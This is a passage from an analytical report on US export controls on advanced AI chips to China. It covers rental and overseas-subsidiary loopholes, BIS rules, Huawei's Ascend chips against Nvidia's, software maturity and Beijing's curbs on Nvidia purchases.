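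The records are good evidence of a very large rental business but not of smuggling, although Megaspeed is suspected of both. They do not show any hardware reaching China or who used the computing power. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026 over concerns about possible chip diversion. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

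### Closing the overseas route

Shipping chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary is legally different from renting chips to it. Since November 2023, US rules had required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. In January 2025, the Biden administration moved this requirement into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

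BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that it did. BIS presented this as a clarification, but Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* described it as an attempt to close a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier. The guidance also let legitimate data centre operators keep using chips they already had.

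Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries received during that year, but one anonymous industry source told Reuters that they received hundreds of thousands. Epoch counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so 260,000 B200s would match the computing power in its central estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. This route may therefore have mattered as much as smuggling, though a single source is weak evidence.

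The May guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips owned by others. BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

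The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for American buyers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about whether some of the earlier rentals had been legal "contestable".

McGuire says Chinese-owned companies in the United States can still buy the chips without a licence. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers, the California server maker Aivres, has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

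## Could stockpiles and Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's?

Stockpiles and Huawei's chips have partly replaced Nvidia's. Tencent was still using stockpiled chips in 2025, and Huawei supplied 28% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, compared with 34% for Nvidia. But Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia's chips for training, and Huawei can't make enough of its own. Even so, Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and by late 2026 it was keeping out H200s that Washington was willing to license.

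### Ye's Huawei story

In the story of 20 October 2023, analysts told Ye that the new ban on the A800 and H800 could help Huawei expand in China's $7 billion market for AI chips, of which Nvidia held more than 90%. Jiang Yifan, an analyst at the brokerage Guotai Junan Securities, wrote on social media that Washington had given Huawei's Ascend chips "a huge gift".

The most specific claim about Huawei's chips came from Jiang Tao, a senior vice president at the Chinese AI software company iFlyTek, who said on an earnings call that the Ascend 910B was "comparable to Nvidia's A100". iFlyTek had a stake in Huawei's success, because Washington had blacklisted iFlyTek in 2019 and it was building AI infrastructure with Huawei. Matching the A100 would also still have left Huawei behind Nvidia, which was already selling the faster H100 outside China.

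Still, iFlyTek's claim was roughly right about the hardware. In *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, also rates the 910B's specifications as about equal to the A100's. But it found that problems in use made Huawei's chips less useful than their specifications suggest. Ye had likewise reported in 2023 that Huawei's chips had raw computing power comparable to Nvidia's but lagged in performance.

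### Why the chips were not interchangeable

Raw computing power is the number of calculations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait for data. A better guide is:

useful speed = peak speed × share of the peak that the software achieves

Suppose two chips have the same peak speed, but software reaches 40% of it on one and 25% on the other. A training run that takes 30 days on the first would take 48 days on the second.

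Developers usually describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, with instructions like "multiply these two tables of numbers". CUDA, Nvidia's software, supplies the small programs that carry out each instruction on the chip, splitting the work among the chip's processor units and fetching the data each one needs. Developers have written most AI models with CUDA, which lets them move a model between Nvidia chips without much trouble. Huawei's CANN does the same job for Ascend chips, but MERICS describes it as far less mature.

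Ordinary PyTorch code moves from CUDA to CANN fairly easily, since Huawei writes extensions that let PyTorch run on its chips. Developers then have to rewrite anything they made specifically for Nvidia's hardware, such as DeepSeek's code for using part of each H800 to move data. They must also check that the new version gives the same results and tune it again so that chips don't sit idle. The training run may still fail after this work. MERICS reported random, frequent crashes from which Huawei's chips did not recover, and one failed chip can halt thousands of others during training.

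Because Huawei kept changing CANN, a model adapted for the 910B would also need significant changes to run on a later Ascend chip. Some smaller Chinese chipmakers, such as Moore Threads, instead offer software that lets CUDA code run on their chips. Customers then don't have to rewrite their code, but it runs less efficiently because Nvidia designs CUDA around its own hardware, and the software needs constant upkeep because Nvidia updates CUDA regularly. Huawei has stuck with CANN and opened it to outside developers in August 2025, according to the summary of Caixin's *Huawei’s Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia’s Void in China* (2025).

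Woz Ahmed, a consultant and former chip design executive, told Ye that Huawei would need "5 or 10 years" to get "in the ballpark". It would have to match the support Nvidia had built around its chips, including help for customers moving their data and models. American companies also already held key GPU patents. Charlie Chai of 86Research was more optimistic, saying Nvidia's lead was not "an insurmountable obstacle" if Chinese chipmakers had enough time and a large customer base.

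These views differ less than they appear to, since Chai gave no date and 10 years might well count as enough time. Ahmed's shorter estimate runs to October 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. Chai was right that customers would help Huawei, and the US and Chinese governments have since pushed many of them towards it. Neither man, as quoted, considered how many chips Huawei could make, though limited production has held it back at least as much as its software.

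### Tencent's stockpile

On 15 November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough Nvidia chips to develop its Hunyuan model "for at least a couple more generations". Ye reported that the stock included H800s. Lau planned to keep most of the best chips for training, move much of the inference to weaker ones, and look for Chinese suppliers of training chips. He also said the ban would reduce the company's ability to rent out chips through its cloud business, presumably because Tencent now needed them itself.

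Lau was addressing investors' advisers, so he had good reason to sound calm. The story doesn't give the number of chips in the stockpile or the length of a "generation", so the promise is hard to test. The remark about cloud services is more convincing because it was bad news for the same audience.

Tencent still sounded comfortable in May 2025. Lau said it was using stockpiled chips in businesses that made money and had recently trained its language models on "a smaller cluster" of GPUs with very good results, according to Caixin's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) reported that September that the company said it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to Chinese hardware, though that doesn't mean it could train the best models on Chinese chips.

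Lau's 2023 forecast therefore seems to have held for at least 18 months. But Tencent also bought H20s, which Nvidia could sell in China without a licence until April 2025, so nobody outside the company can tell how long its original stockpile of H800s would have lasted on its own.

### Early orders for Huawei's chips

Baidu had turned to Huawei before the October 2023 ban. That August it ordered 1,600 Ascend 910Bs for 200 servers, according to *Baidu placed AI chip order from Huawei in shift away from Nvidia* (2023), a Reuters exclusive carried by The Hans India. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said Baidu was preparing for a future in which it might not be able to buy from Nvidia. Huawei had delivered about 1,000 of the chips by October. The shift that Ye's analysts were predicting had therefore already begun, but on a small scale, since the whole order had fewer chips than the 2,048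 H800s DeepSeek used for one training run.

Demand for Nvidia's H20 was then weak. In May 2024 distributors were selling it for about 100,000 yuan ($13,800), while Huawei's 910B cost more than 120,000, according to *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Dylan Patel, founder of the research group SemiAnalysis, said the H20 cost more to make than the H100 but sold for half as much. Nvidia was giving up a lot of profit to keep its customers.

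The H20's lower price may have reflected a shortage of Huawei's chips rather than a belief among buyers that the H20 was worse. By MERICS's count, Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in 2024, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips. But Reuters found more than a dozen state buyers interested in Huawei's 910B over six months and only five interested in the H20, though the procurement records it checked were incomplete.

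ByteDance seems to have run into the shortage. Reuters reported in September 2024 that the company planned to train a model on 910Bs, but one source said Huawei was delivering them too slowly (Meyer, 2024, *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*). ByteDance denied that it was working on a new model.

### Huawei's rise by 2026

In September 2025 Huawei broke years of secrecy about its chip plans. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, announced the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for 2027 and the 970 for 2028, and promised to double computing power with each release. Huawei also planned to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its existing system linked 384 chips, and one due in late 2026 would link 8,192, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*, a Reuters story.

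Huawei's sales grew quickly. In 2025, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI chips in China, or 55% of the total, according to figures from the research firm IDC obtained by Pan and Chen (2026) of Reuters. Huawei shipped 812,000, about 20%, according to the Khaleej Times version of their story, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), also citing IDC data seen by Reuters, reported that Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

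Xu went further in September 2026 and claimed that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Huawei conceded that data on Nvidia's share was hard to collect. IDC's figures for the first half of the year contradict Xu's claim, though Huawei may have moved ahead since.

IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34%, or whether the total included smuggled models such as the B200, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Few H200s had reached China by that July, so most of the 678,000 were probably other models. Weaker chips that comply with US rules sell very well. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import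 approval* (2026), another Reuters story. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, five times the entire market in Ye's 2023 story.

Chip counts also overstate Huawei's capacity because its chips are less powerful than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia's worldwide output to match 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. In 8-bit calculations, the better version of the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects the gap to be wider in practice because Nvidia's CUDA software uses its chips more efficiently.

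Other comparisons are more favorable to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* cites a study that placed the older 910C close to the H100 in computing power. Both assessments may be fair, since results depend on the number format and Huawei used less silicon in the 950 than in the 910C. Epoch thinks Huawei did this because SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer it relies on, produces too many defective chips when they are large.

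Huawei has also relied on stockpiled parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. This memory feeds data to the processor very quickly, and Chinese factories can't yet make much of it. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its foreign stock in 2026. Half of that year's output is a version of the 950 with slower memory, which Huawei designed for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

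Huawei's chips have made the least progress in training. MERICS reported in 2025 that DeepSeek considered the 910C inadequate for training. A year later Tom's Hardware saw real competition from Chinese chips in inference but not in training. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, made the same distinction.

### Beijing's guidance and bans

Beijing, like Washington, has cut into Nvidia's sales. It has often done so by giving companies private instructions, which reporters learned about from anonymous sources. None of this reporting is known to be Ye's.

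Chinese regulators began by issuing guidance to steer AI companies away from the H20, according to Meyer, who cites a September 2024 Bloomberg report. In the summer of 2025, officials summoned Tencent, ByteDance and others to explain their H20 purchases and raised concerns about information security, but did not order them to stop buying. Demand stayed strong because Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon could not supply enough chips, four people told Reuters (*Chinese tech giants pursue Nvidia AI chips despite Beijing's warning*, 2025).

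Later that September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders. Semafor called this a ban. But in a story that November, Reuters said only that China had "discouraged" such purchases, so it is unclear how binding the order was.

The same November story, Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), describes a much firmer measure, under which new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters' sources still called the measure "guidance", did not identify the regulator responsible, and were unsure whether it applied nationwide. It could apply widely,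 however, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money.

Beijing was already promoting Huawei and other Chinese suppliers when Washington agreed to license the H200, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The Financial Times reported that Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia chips only in operations abroad, while US rules required them to use the chips in China. This conflict left H200 shipments stuck in customs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

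Beijing relaxed its stance on Nvidia's chips slightly in July 2026. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, while using Chinese chips first for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported that analysts thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received some H200s and a few other companies could soon do so. But most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James.

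Two people told Reuters, in the story that AsiaOne carried, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Huawei shipped fewer chips than that in the first half of the year. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

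By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person familiar with the market. Buyers would have little reason to pay that if Huawei could supply an adequate substitute.
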